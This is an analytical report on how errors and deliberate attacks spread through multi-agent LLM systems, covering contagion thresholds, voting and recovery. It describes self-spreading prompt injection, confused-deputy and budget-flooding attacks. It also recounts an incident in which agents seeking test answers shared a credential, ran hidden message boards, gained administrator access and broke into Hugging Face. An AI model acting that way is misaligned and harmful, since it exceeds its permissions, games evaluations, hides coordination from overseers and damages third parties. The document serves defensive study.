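An error grows if each wrong output leads to more than one further wrong output on average, the same threshold as for an infectious disease. Suppose four agents read each output, and each has a 30% chance of accepting a false statement in it. One wrong output then leads to an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 further wrong outputs, those lead to 1.44, and the error grows. If the chance is only 20%, each wrong output leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the error dies out after an average of five wrong outputs, counting the first.

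Above the threshold, a faster fleet does more damage before anyone notices. Suppose each round of copying takes half an hour and someone discovers the error after five hours. By then, ten rounds have produced about 32 wrong outputs. A fleet twice as fast would complete twenty rounds and produce about 225. In practice, growth slows once most agents have processed the statement. Below the threshold, doubling the speed makes little difference, because the average total of wrong outputs never exceeds five.

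The threshold is based on an average, so most errors can die out by chance even in a fleet above it. With four readers and 30% acceptance, about 60% of errors disappear this way.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, split the process into stages that an operator can see in message logs. An agent has not met the claim, has received it without repeating it, is passing it on as true, or has rejected it and still has the evidence against it. An agent that loses this evidence can accept the claim again. If all agents and links are alike, the number of further wrong agents per wrong agent is

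R = q × τ × k.

Here k is the number of readers, τ is how many times a wrong agent exposes each reader to the claim before it stops, and q is the chance that an exposed agent accepts the claim. Checking claims before repeating them lowers q, and correcting a wrong agent sooner lowers τ.

Niu and colleagues tested the effect of k, the number of readers, with six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and 36 invented tasks. One agent started with a false claim. With two, four and five readers, it misled an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others in the first round. Readers accepted the claim a third of the time in every network, so the number misled rose in proportion to k, as predicted.

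In the 12 tasks that the team ran to the end, however, only 20% of the other agents adopted the claim when it had two readers, and 33% when it had four or five. When everyone reads everyone, all the agents see the claim in the first round, so it cannot reach any new agents after that. Six copies of one model may also accept or reject the same claims together, so the 33% could mean that nearly all readers accepted a third of the claims.

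Agents also use links to compare answers, so removing links can make them less accurate. In one calculation, Niu and colleagues assume 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, independently of one another. An agent has to hear from 16 others before a simple majority is right 90% of the time. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, 16 links per agent give R = 0.64, and the network stays below the threshold up to 24 links. With q = 2/3, even 16 links give R = 1.28, so no network can reach 90% accuracy and stay below the threshold.

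The number of readers stops mattering if a sender has to divide a fixed amount of communication among them, because each reader gets less as more are added. This may be true of an agent that discusses its work with one colleague at a time. The number of readers still matters for a shared file, because every reader gets the whole statement.

### Why the hub is the worst place for an error

In most fleets, some agents have far more readers than others. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this with a table A, in which aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j and 0 otherwise. The probability sᵢ that agent i holds the error changes from one round to the next as

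sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))].

The first term covers agents that already hold the error and drop it with probability δ. The second covers agents that don't hold it yet. Each wrong agent they read convinces them with probability β, and one success is enough. While the error is still rare, it grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A) is the leading eigenvalue of the table.

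Suppose every agent has a score, and its new score is the sum of the scores of the agents it reads. For some sets of scores, this multiplies every score by the same factor. The set with the largest factor is the leading eigenvector, and ρ(A) is that factor. For example, suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with nine workers. If the coordinator has a score of 3 and each worker has a score of 1, the new scores are 9 for the coordinator and 3 for each worker, so ρ(A) = 3.

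If agents accept errors 40% of the time and hold them for one round, an error grows in this network because the eigenvalue, 3, gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is above 1. The coordinator misleads 3.6 workers on average, and they pass the error back to it 1.44 times. Using the average number of readers per agent, 1.8, would give 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 and wrongly suggest that the error is harmless. An early error also has three times the effect if it starts with the coordinator, whose score is three times a worker's.

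Xie and colleagues found an even larger gap in experiments with LangGraph and CrewAI, two popular frameworks for building agent teams, both arranged as a coordinator with workers. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when the error started with the coordinator. When it started with a worker, the rate was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the coordinator first had to accept the error.

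In another test, the team added a plausible but outdated notice about a data source to the first agent's instructions. In five of six frameworks, including some with agents assigned to review the work, every agent ended up repeating the notice or relying on it. The error moved step by step through chains, and it reached nearly all agents within three steps in networks where every agent communicates with every other.

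These rates probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because agents give special weight to their instructions. The experiment also hardly tests the threshold, because almost any network would have been above it. The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error.

The threshold also doesn't show whether an error will reach the end of a chain. In a one-way chain, each output has one reader and ρ(A) is zero, so an error can't multiply, but agents can still pass it along. If each agent accepts an error from the one before it 92% of the time, the rate Xie and colleagues fitted for layered systems, an error at the start of a five-agent chain reaches the last agent 72% of the time. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which studied how agents that grade work pass on their preferences, found that influence weakened at each link in every chain it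 tested, while fully connected networks could amplify it. A chain therefore limits how many agents are wrong, but the error may still appear in the final result if the last agent delivers it.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that it is worse to correct an error late. When they corrected the error at the second step, the agents had produced 1.0 rounds of wrong material on average, compared with 3.9 at the sixth step. That is a good reason to look for errors early, but the measure was bound to rise with later correction, because it counts what agents produced beforehand. It doesn't show how hard the correction was.

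### One faulty worker

A coordinator that is working correctly can stop a worker's error. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using six systems that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They made one worker faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages. They did not tell the other agents about the fault.

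Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and 5.5% in hierarchical systems. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical systems, 12.1% for one kind of fault and 9.2% for the other, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the top agent, which sees several answers to the same question. In one of the two hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a third judges. A manager that gives each worker a different job would have nothing to compare, so the result may come more from having a second answer than from hierarchy.

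The damage also depended on the task and the error. Performance fell by 22.6% when the agents wrote code and by 4.7% when they translated. Obvious errors sometimes did no harm because another agent asked for a correction. In one case, the faulty agent then fixed an older bug as well. Agents were less likely to catch subtle errors. Agents that had spotted a bug accepted the same code once it included a comment saying the bug had been corrected.

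The researchers corrupted only worker agents in the main experiment, but in a smaller test they also corrupted agents that assign work. MetaGPT, a coding team, scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Camel, another coding team, scored 29.3 when the agent following instructions was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving them was. This fits the hub result, though the differences are smaller.

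Two additions protected the teams. A "challenger" instruction tells every agent to question what it receives. An "inspector" is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. The table shows the percentage of coding problems that a chain of three agents solved.

| Fault | No protection | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Worker with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
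| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the challenger and the inspector recovered 96.4% of the loss from faulty instructions and 93% of the loss from altered messages. The challenger needs no extra agent and recovered most of the loss by itself. An inspector that reads every message could slow down a large fleet of agents, as the merging agent did at Cursor.

### Noticing an error and recovering from it

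A reviewer helps only if it is free to disagree. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems, each running on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and uses a judge to send wrong answers back for revision. Camel has two agents that shop online together. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved without the fault that a system still solves with it.

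When a plan contained impossible steps, MetaGPT's score fell as low as 44%, while Table-Critic stayed above 89% because its judge caught the problem. When Jia and colleagues then told agents to trust whatever they received, MetaGPT's score fell to zero. Table-Critic kept 71% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 followed the instruction and approved wrong answers, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it.

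A stronger model still helped against other faults. When invented facts entered MetaGPT, it kept 45% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 was better at checking what it received against the original task.

Shared records can limit errors as well as spread them. When a message lost essential information, MetaGPT scored above 90% because later agents could look up the missing information in a common message pool. Camel has no such pool and scored about 67%. But each system did a different kind of task, so part of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the design.

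Jia and colleagues also measured separately whether a system reacted to a fault, repaired it and then finished the task. When tool calls were faulty, the systems reacted in at least 85% of cases and repaired every fault they reacted to. Yet in the worst case, only a little over 61% of those tasks succeeded. A system can still lose context or make later mistakes after it repairs a call, so an operator who counts repairs would overestimate recovery.

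### Why studies disagree about central designs

*When Messages Go Wrong* found that flat systems still succeeded in 53.0% of runs with lost, delayed or damaged messages, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies. The study covered 100 tasks in 29,000 runs. Its result conflicts with the earlier evidence, which seemed to show that a central agent that checks the work is good protection as long as it is healthy.

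Almost all of the flat design's advantage came from the step in which an agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. When the message was lost at that step, flat systems succeeded about 67 percentage points more often. For faults at earlier steps, the difference was below 0.7 points. In the flat design, the evidence could also reach the deciding agent by another path. Switching to the flat design turned 19% to 27% of failed runs into successes, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for changing the model.

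The two results are compatible because both kinds of system had some duplication. The hierarchies that Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested had a second answer to compare with the faulty one, and the flat systems in *When Messages Go Wrong* had a second path for the evidence. An operator should therefore check what a system duplicates before considering whether it is hierarchical or flat.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures without planting errors. It first covered 180 combinations of model, architecture and task and now covers 260, all with matched computing budgets. It reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4. These figures are easy to misread, as the failure rates show.

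| Architecture | "Error amplification" | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7% |
| Coordinator plus links between workers | 5.1 | 54.8% |

The first column uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. They never read each other's work, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them, so nothing spreads from one agent to another. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures such as efficiency, amplification did not significantly predict performance.

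Whether a central coordinator helped depended on the task. In financial analysis, it raised the success rate by 81% relative to a single agent, because several agents could research different parts at once. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, it cut the success rate by 50%.

| Study | What goes wrong | Where it enters | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zhou and colleagues | Subtle mistakes | One worker | Hierarchy with several answers to compare |
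| Xie and colleagues | A false notice | Coordinator or worker | Central design, if the coordinator is healthy |
| *When Messages Go Wrong* | Lost or damaged messages | Handover of evidence | Flat design with a second path |
| Jia and colleagues | 15 types of fault | Instructions, outputs or messages | A judge that can send work back |
| Kim and colleagues | The agents' own mistakes | Anywhere | Depends on the task |

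The models differ too, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and the experiment on blind trust shows that a stronger model can reverse a result. Failures also vary with the network's design. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that in systems with a central coordinator, the coordinator's checks gradually stop matching what the workers do, while in systems with a shared message pool, agents reinterpret what earlier agents meant. A check that works in one design may therefore miss the typical error in another.

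### Why splitting a task adds no redundancy

When each agent does a different part of a job, having more agents doesn't protect against any one agent's mistakes. If a job has ten parts that must all be right, and each agent is right 95% of the time, the whole job is right only about 60% of the time.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) compares agents with circuits made of unreliable parts. Such a circuit can outvote a faulty part because several parts compute the same thing. When a team of agents splits a task, each worker produces a different piece of the answer, so no other result can replace one that is lost or wrong.

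Rong He then asks how many of the workers' findings reach the agent at the top. If a task has N findings and k tiers of agents summarise them, the expected number that survives is

Y = Cᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × N^(1−δ).

In this formula, C is the share of findings that survives a summary when there is only one finding to summarise, μ is the chance that a worker understands its brief, and δ measures how quickly findings get lost as an agent's context fills. The last factor is the same for every arrangement, because arrangements with smaller contexts lose less at each tier but have more tiers. Each extra tier multiplies the result by C × μ, which is below 1, so splitting the work can only lose findings.

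From records of research agents and agent teams, Rong He estimates C at 0.571 and μ at 0.939. A system with a second tier therefore keeps about 54% of what a single agent would keep, and one with a third tier keeps about 29%. The true loss may be smaller, because C is estimated from whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, which counts results the agent had no use for as lost.

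Extra tiers help in a different way, by keeping errors away from the top agent, whose context lasts for the whole task. Suppose there are 100 findings and each item the top agent reads has a 2% chance of being wrong. If it reads all 100, its context has a 13% chance of staying error-free. If ten workers summarise ten findings each, it reads only ten summaries, and the chance rises to 82%. Rong He weighs this benefit against the lost findings and gets an optimum of two or three tiers for typical tasks.

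This benefit depends on the generous assumption that a summary of ten findings has the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single finding. If workers passed on every error they received, the ten summaries would contain as many errors as the 100 findings, and the top agent would be no safer. The extra tier protects the top agent only if workers filter errors out or happen to drop them along with other findings. The model also treats one wrong fact as a complete failure, which Rong He concedes is too harsh.

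### Predicting the spread from local measurements

An operator can't plant errors in every part of a working fleet to learn how they spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose REPA, a method that uses the behaviour of individual agents to predict how errors spread. They run each sample task with and without a planted error and score how much each agent's input and output change. REPA fits one set of factors for how changes reach an agent's input and another for how the agent passes them on. It then multiplies the factors along each path and adds the results.

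If each of three agents in a row halves the error it receives, an eighth of the original error remains at the end. If two such chains both receive the error and feed the final answer with equal weight, their contributions add up to a quarter. An agent that multiplies the error by a factor above 1 makes it worse.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six kinds of workflow with three Qwen models. Its ranking of errors by their effect on the final output correlated with the measured ranking at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicts the output directly from the original error. REPA's advantage was smaller in predicting the size of the effect, where its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct method. It is therefore better suited to finding a workflow's weak points than to predicting how much an error will affect the output.

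In the same experiments, the harm from an error depended heavily on where it entered. A factual error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error in the input shared by all agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. A shared error reaches every agent directly, so rearranging the links between agents would not stop it. The false design document in the coding fleet is an error of this kind.

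Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose which agent to repair. They disabled part of one agent's role, which lowered the system's accuracy from 32% to about 17%, and then had each method choose one agent whose instructions would be restored. Restoring the agent REPA chose brought accuracy back to 31%. The agent whose output had changed most was often the wrong one to repair, since it might only be passing on a problem from earlier in the workflow. Stable estimates required about 100 measurements per agent, and an operator would probably have to repeat them after changing a model or its instructions.

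## How do deliberate attacks differ from accidents?

An attack can follow the same paths as an accident, but an attacker can choose where and when to strike, adapt to the defences, and use one weakness against every copy of a model.

An accidental error usually starts with a worker, because most agents are workers. An attacker would prefer to target the coordinator, because a false notice that started there reached every agent in experiments by Xie and colleagues. But the coordinator may be hard to reach. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that only a few agents in a large project deal with the outside world. To influence the others, an attacker needs instructions that agents will pass on to each other.

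Timing matters most when the load varies. Suppose a fleet runs at 95% of its capacity for four hours a day and at 50% for the rest. The backlog from a stop in the busy hours takes 19 times as long to clear as the backlog from an equally long stop in the quiet hours. An accident at a random moment has a one-in-six chance of falling in the busy period, while an attacker can strike as that period begins. If retries can sustain the overload, as they did on Zhang and Wang's server, the attacker can also end the attack early. A hostile agent can also behave well at first, which is why Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026), in *TodyComm*, test teams whose members turn hostile at unpredictable moments.

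Attackers can adapt to defences. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested a defence that marks messages from other agents with a special symbol. It stopped every attack until they changed the attack to get around the symbol, and then 76% succeeded. With AI, this kind of trial and error takes little effort. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face failed, but Hugging Face stressed "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". Defenders can automate trial and error too. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI trained an AI attacker that refines its attempts against a simulated agent, to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

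When one of forty agents crashes by chance, the other 39 usually keep working. But forty copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a text that misleads one will probably mislead many. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) developed one set of instructions for each model it attacked, and these also worked in simulated workplaces and for purposes that were not used in developing them.

### Instructions planted in shared data

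A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so an agent may obey an instruction that it finds in a document. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a document, which is called prompt injection. In a multi-agent system, the attacker can also include an instruction to pass the planted text on to other agents.

In an early measurement, Lee and Tiwari let 10 to 50 copies of GPT-4o talk in random pairs, with one copy following planted instructions from the start. The instructions spread to all ten agents in the smallest group after 4.7 turns on average, and to all fifty in the largest after about 10.7. The largest group had five times as many agents but took little more than twice as long, because the number of infected agents at first grew almost exponentially. This growth required text that raised its own priority in the agents' memory.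 Without that text, the infection died out after about three turns.

In tests on chains of agents that handled documents and email, the attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages. In this case, the safer design also used fewer tokens.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that how readily an idea spreads between agents now depends heavily on the model and the idea. In one experiment, six coding agents shared a task queue, and one promoted an ideology to the others. A belief in AI supremacy spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among copies of GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless enthusiasms, such as a love of whales, spread more easily.

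In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversations between meetings, so an instruction survived only if an agent had saved it. Some instructions to carry out a specific action kept spreading from agent to agent at a steady rate. An agent passed them on in 55% of meetings if it had saved them in a file it loads at every startup, and in 17% if it had saved them elsewhere. A more capable model is not always safer, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible in this experiment as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

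A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all transmission. Unlike the special symbol, the warning still worked when the researchers developed new attacks against it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the instructions. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

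One of its results even supports keeping agents busy. Agents with coding tasks spread the instructions less than idle ones did, mainly because infected agents turned to their work and passed nothing on.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives more reason for concern. It simulated groups of 3 to 12 personal assistants that belonged to different people and were connected only by the files their users shared. The researchers planted instructions in one file and followed them through 36 simulated workplaces and private settings.

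| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in a row | Chance of adopting it after reading an infected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, the instructions reached 60–80% of assistants even with GPT-5.6 Luna. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, enough for the number of infections to grow.

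The set-up helped the attacker because all assistants in a group used the same model and could send files to the attacker's server, which restored the full instructions whenever an assistant had copied them badly. A fleet without open internet access would block this version of the attack. The attack was also expensive to develop, taking 4,002 test jobs to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped trying to attack Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, but they don't consider it immune, since the attack on Luna had looked about as weak at a similar stage.

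The spread depended more on whether assistants read an infected file than on whether they accepted its instructions. Only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read carried the instructions. More sharing should therefore lead to more infections, but the evidence is mixed. Assistants in the busiest simulations received almost four times as many files from others as those in the quietest, yet the instructions reached a similar share of assistants in both.

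A fleet designed for throughput gives its agents a shared memory so they don't have to relearn what others already know. It may also let them write to that memory without a check, as the software in these simulations did by default. An existing filter caught every infected memory when the researchers tried it, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones that looked like instructions. Somebody would have to review the flagged memories or lose the harmless ones among them.

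### One agent's permissions used for another

An agent that reads incoming email may not have permission to change code, but it can ask a coding agent to do so. The request then comes from a fellow agent and runs with the coding agent's permissions. Security engineers call a coding agent used this way a confused deputy. Lee and Tiwari's simulated data theft worked this way and needed at least three agents with different tools.

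*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) noted that earlier research had ignored attacks on how a system directs work between agents. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) have since studied such attacks in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents belong to different operators, and each agent does part of a task and decides who should do the rest. With current models, a single malicious agent could cause up to 100% of tasks to fail.

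A malicious agent could get an honest one to deliver the wrong answer, so an operator who blames whichever agent produced the bad result would remove the wrong one. Laws and colleagues therefore have every agent sign a record of what it received, did and passed on. An auditing program that reads these records traced 98% of attacks to the right agent, and the signatures added almost no delay. The audit takes place after the attack, so it speeds up recovery but doesn't prevent the damage. The experiments also assume that malicious agents don't work together.

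Broad standing permissions raise throughput because agents never wait for approval, and one shared key is easier to manage than forty separate ones. But if every agent holds the same broad permissions, an attacker who misleads the least protected agent gains as much access as one who misleads the coordinator.

### Flooding a queue or a budget

An attacker can flood a fleet with requests from outside, or get the fleet's own agents to waste their shared budget. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the second method with instructions that make an agent repeat useless work and pass the instructions to its neighbours. In groups of ten agents that could all read each other's messages, the attack blocked 30% to 92% of agents, depending on the model and the software, and peaked in about two turns. When the agents formed a star around one central agent, the attack blocked 92% to 98% of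 them. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the agents chatted freely without a fixed task, so current coding agents may behave differently.

More recently, Laws and colleagues reported that one malicious agent multiplied token use by up to 7.7 and running time by up to 3.2, for example by sending work to agents poorly suited to it.

At the larger figure, a fleet that normally uses 60% of a fixed token limit would reach that limit when the attack affects one job in ten. At 95%, fewer than one job in a hundred is enough. High utilisation therefore makes a flood easier for an attacker to cause, as well as slower to clear.

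A deliberate attack can leave the results intact. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, a 2026 paper on tool calls, the agent still completes its task correctly while its costs multiply, and monitors that check its answers or actions rarely detect the attack. An operator who checks only whether the work is correct may conclude that the fleet needs more capacity and buy it.

One defence is to limit how many tokens each job can use, but a single limit doesn't suit all jobs. The largest agent task measured in *AgentDecarbonizer* used about 160 times as many tokens as the smallest, so a limit high enough for the largest would let an attacker inflate the smallest by the same factor. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) estimates how much each task should need and enforces that limit in software outside the agent's control. Nobody knows how common these attacks are in practice, and *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that there is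 little evidence from deployed systems, at least for attacks delivered through third-party add-on instructions.

### What happened outside the laboratory

In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions between AI systems, published Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The review covers three incidents. In one, a hacking group used teams of Claude agents in an espionage campaign. In another, copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during a British government test. The third, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, has the fullest public record.

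Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a cybersecurity test and looked there for the answers. It was an accident for OpenAI, but Hugging Face faced an opponent that chose its targets and adapted. TechRadar reports that OpenAI later disclosed a similar case involving a German wiki forum.

OpenAI says in its technical report that many of its agents shared one credential for a service that supplied software packages. In May, some began leaving each other notes there, which grew into a message board. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the service to gain administrator access with the shared credential. Their heavy activity brought the service down on 4 July, although nobody had set out to flood it.

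OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new jobs the shared credential. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had started another message board in the same service, and one of them later posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on it. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of its system to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

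Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first message board without detecting it. According to OpenAI, however, on 27 June on-call staff linked the activity to an improvised message board and advised that the test could continue, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board when they repaired the service in July. The repairs closed the known flaws but did not end the agents' cooperation.

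The board spread mistakes along with attack methods. According to *Interactive Alignment* (2026), one early agent shared its discoveries together with a wrong idea of how the test was graded, and later agents accepted both.

Anderson argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a given situation, others are likely to do the same. The situation seems to matter a great deal. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. So most of the agents that joined were probably stuck and already looking for a way around the task, as Anderson also suspects.

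### Why restored capacity is not enough

After an attack, a fleet can clear its backlog, return to its normal rate and still be compromised. The attacker can return if stolen keys are still valid, and restarted agents will reread any planted instructions left in a shared file.

At OpenAI on 19 July, agents found a signing key that earlier agents, running a different model, had left in a shared cache. The key let them create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have kept the later agents out, which required replacing the key and cleaning the cache.

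Fresh copies of a model can also bring a problem back. While the first message board existed, OpenAI trained the agents that started the second one, and it found that training had reinforced this kind of communication. When it understood the scale of the incident, it therefore shut down the whole model family as well as repairing the machines. It disabled 311 message-board repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected databases and storage. On 29 July, six days after reporting that the family was shut down, it found one more copy in use.

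Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar response. The company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began to replace others as a precaution. It also checked that its published software was clean. To find out what the agents had touched, it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the job because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

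Cleaning agents one at a time may never end an infection. In a standard epidemic model, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β, where γ is the chance that an infected agent is cleaned in each cycle and β is the number of agents it would infect per cycle if all the others were clean. With γ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, half the fleet stays infected. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses this kind of model, and in one of its projections the infected share settles at 37% to 58%.

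In the model, cleaned agents are as vulnerable as before. Operators can do better by stopping every agent, cleaning the shared files and adding a defence before restarting. A rolling restart, which replaces a few agents at a time, protects throughput but lets the remaining infected agents reach the new ones. Reid and colleagues emphasise that an operator can't clean agents in other organisations that have read the same files.

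The operator also needs to wait longer after an attack than after an accident before declaring the fleet recovered. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one file was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it, and some chains of infection paused for more than 20 steps before they resumed.

Jobs keep arriving during these checks. Suppose the invented coding fleet, which can process 75 jobs an hour, stops for eight hours while staff replace keys and inspect files. If 60 jobs arrive each hour, 480 are waiting when it restarts, and clearing them takes 32 hours. If 72 arrive each hour, 576 are waiting, and clearing them takes 192 hours, or eight days. The operator of the busier fleet therefore has much more to gain from restarting before the checks are complete.

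## When do extra agents make a system more reliable?

Suppose the operator of the invented coding fleet can afford twenty more agents. The operator could use them as spare capacity, so that the fleet runs at lower utilisation and clears a backlog sooner. The operator could instead keep them on standby to replace working agents that fail, or have them repeat other agents' jobs and decide each result by majority vote.

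Spare capacity helps after an outage or a surge, but it doesn't correct wrong answers. A standby copy can replace an agent that has crashed, but a crash check won't catch an agent that is still running and confidently producing bad work. Having several agents do the same job and vote on the answer can correct a mistake that nobody has noticed, but it uses the extra capacity on every job, not just after a failure.

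### How a vote fails

Suppose three agents answer the same question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five agents, this falls to 0.9%.

But an ambiguous instruction or a false document can mislead all the agents at once, which is a common-cause failure. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a standard method from safety engineering to include such failures. They assume that a fixed share of failures has a common cause and defeats every agent, while the rest are independent. If the share is 30%, the common cause strikes 3% of the time. Otherwise, each agent is wrong with probability

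q = (0.10 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) = 7.2%.

At least two of the three are then wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, or 1.5%. The majority is therefore wrong 3% + 0.97 × 1.5% = 4.4% of the time. Using five agents reduces this only to 3.3%, and adding more cannot bring it below 3%.

The program that combines the answers, called the voter, can fail too. If it fails with probability v, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v) × 4.4%. A voter that fails 5% of the time raises the system's failure rate to 9.2%, which is hardly better than one agent's.

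The calculation underestimates reliability for questions with many possible wrong answers. Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that agents that are wrong in different ways split their votes, so the most common answer can be right even if most agents are wrong.

### A vote between three models

Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on a system that reads web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and lists the official hazard statements for a substance. They ran three models ten times on each of nine substances. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The table shows the results for the other seven.

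| Who answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, so it was much better than either of the weaker models. But GPT-5-mini alone made no mistakes and cost less than running all three models. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a vote with the best single agent, not the average one. Voting is more useful if the operator doesn't know which model is best, or if the best model varies by task.

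The vote failed only once, after a call to Gemini was lost to a server error. The two remaining agents then had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. An outage can therefore leave the system running without the protection of a vote.

The researchers also estimated that, for a mix of easier and harder substances, the vote would fail 3.6% to 6.2% of the time, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best agent and 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle agent. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the vote's failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, removing most of its advantage over the middle agent.

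In these estimates, raising the share of failures with a common cause from zero to 100% increased the upper figure only from 6.2% to 7.2%. However, that share covers only the best agent's failures, and the best agent almost never failed. The method leaves out failures shared only by the two weaker agents, which would be enough to lose the vote. Those two never failed together in the test, but it included so few substances that this could easily be chance.

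### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

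Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation between their errors, ρ̄, was 0.56. For n judges, the effective number of independent judges is

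n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ̄),

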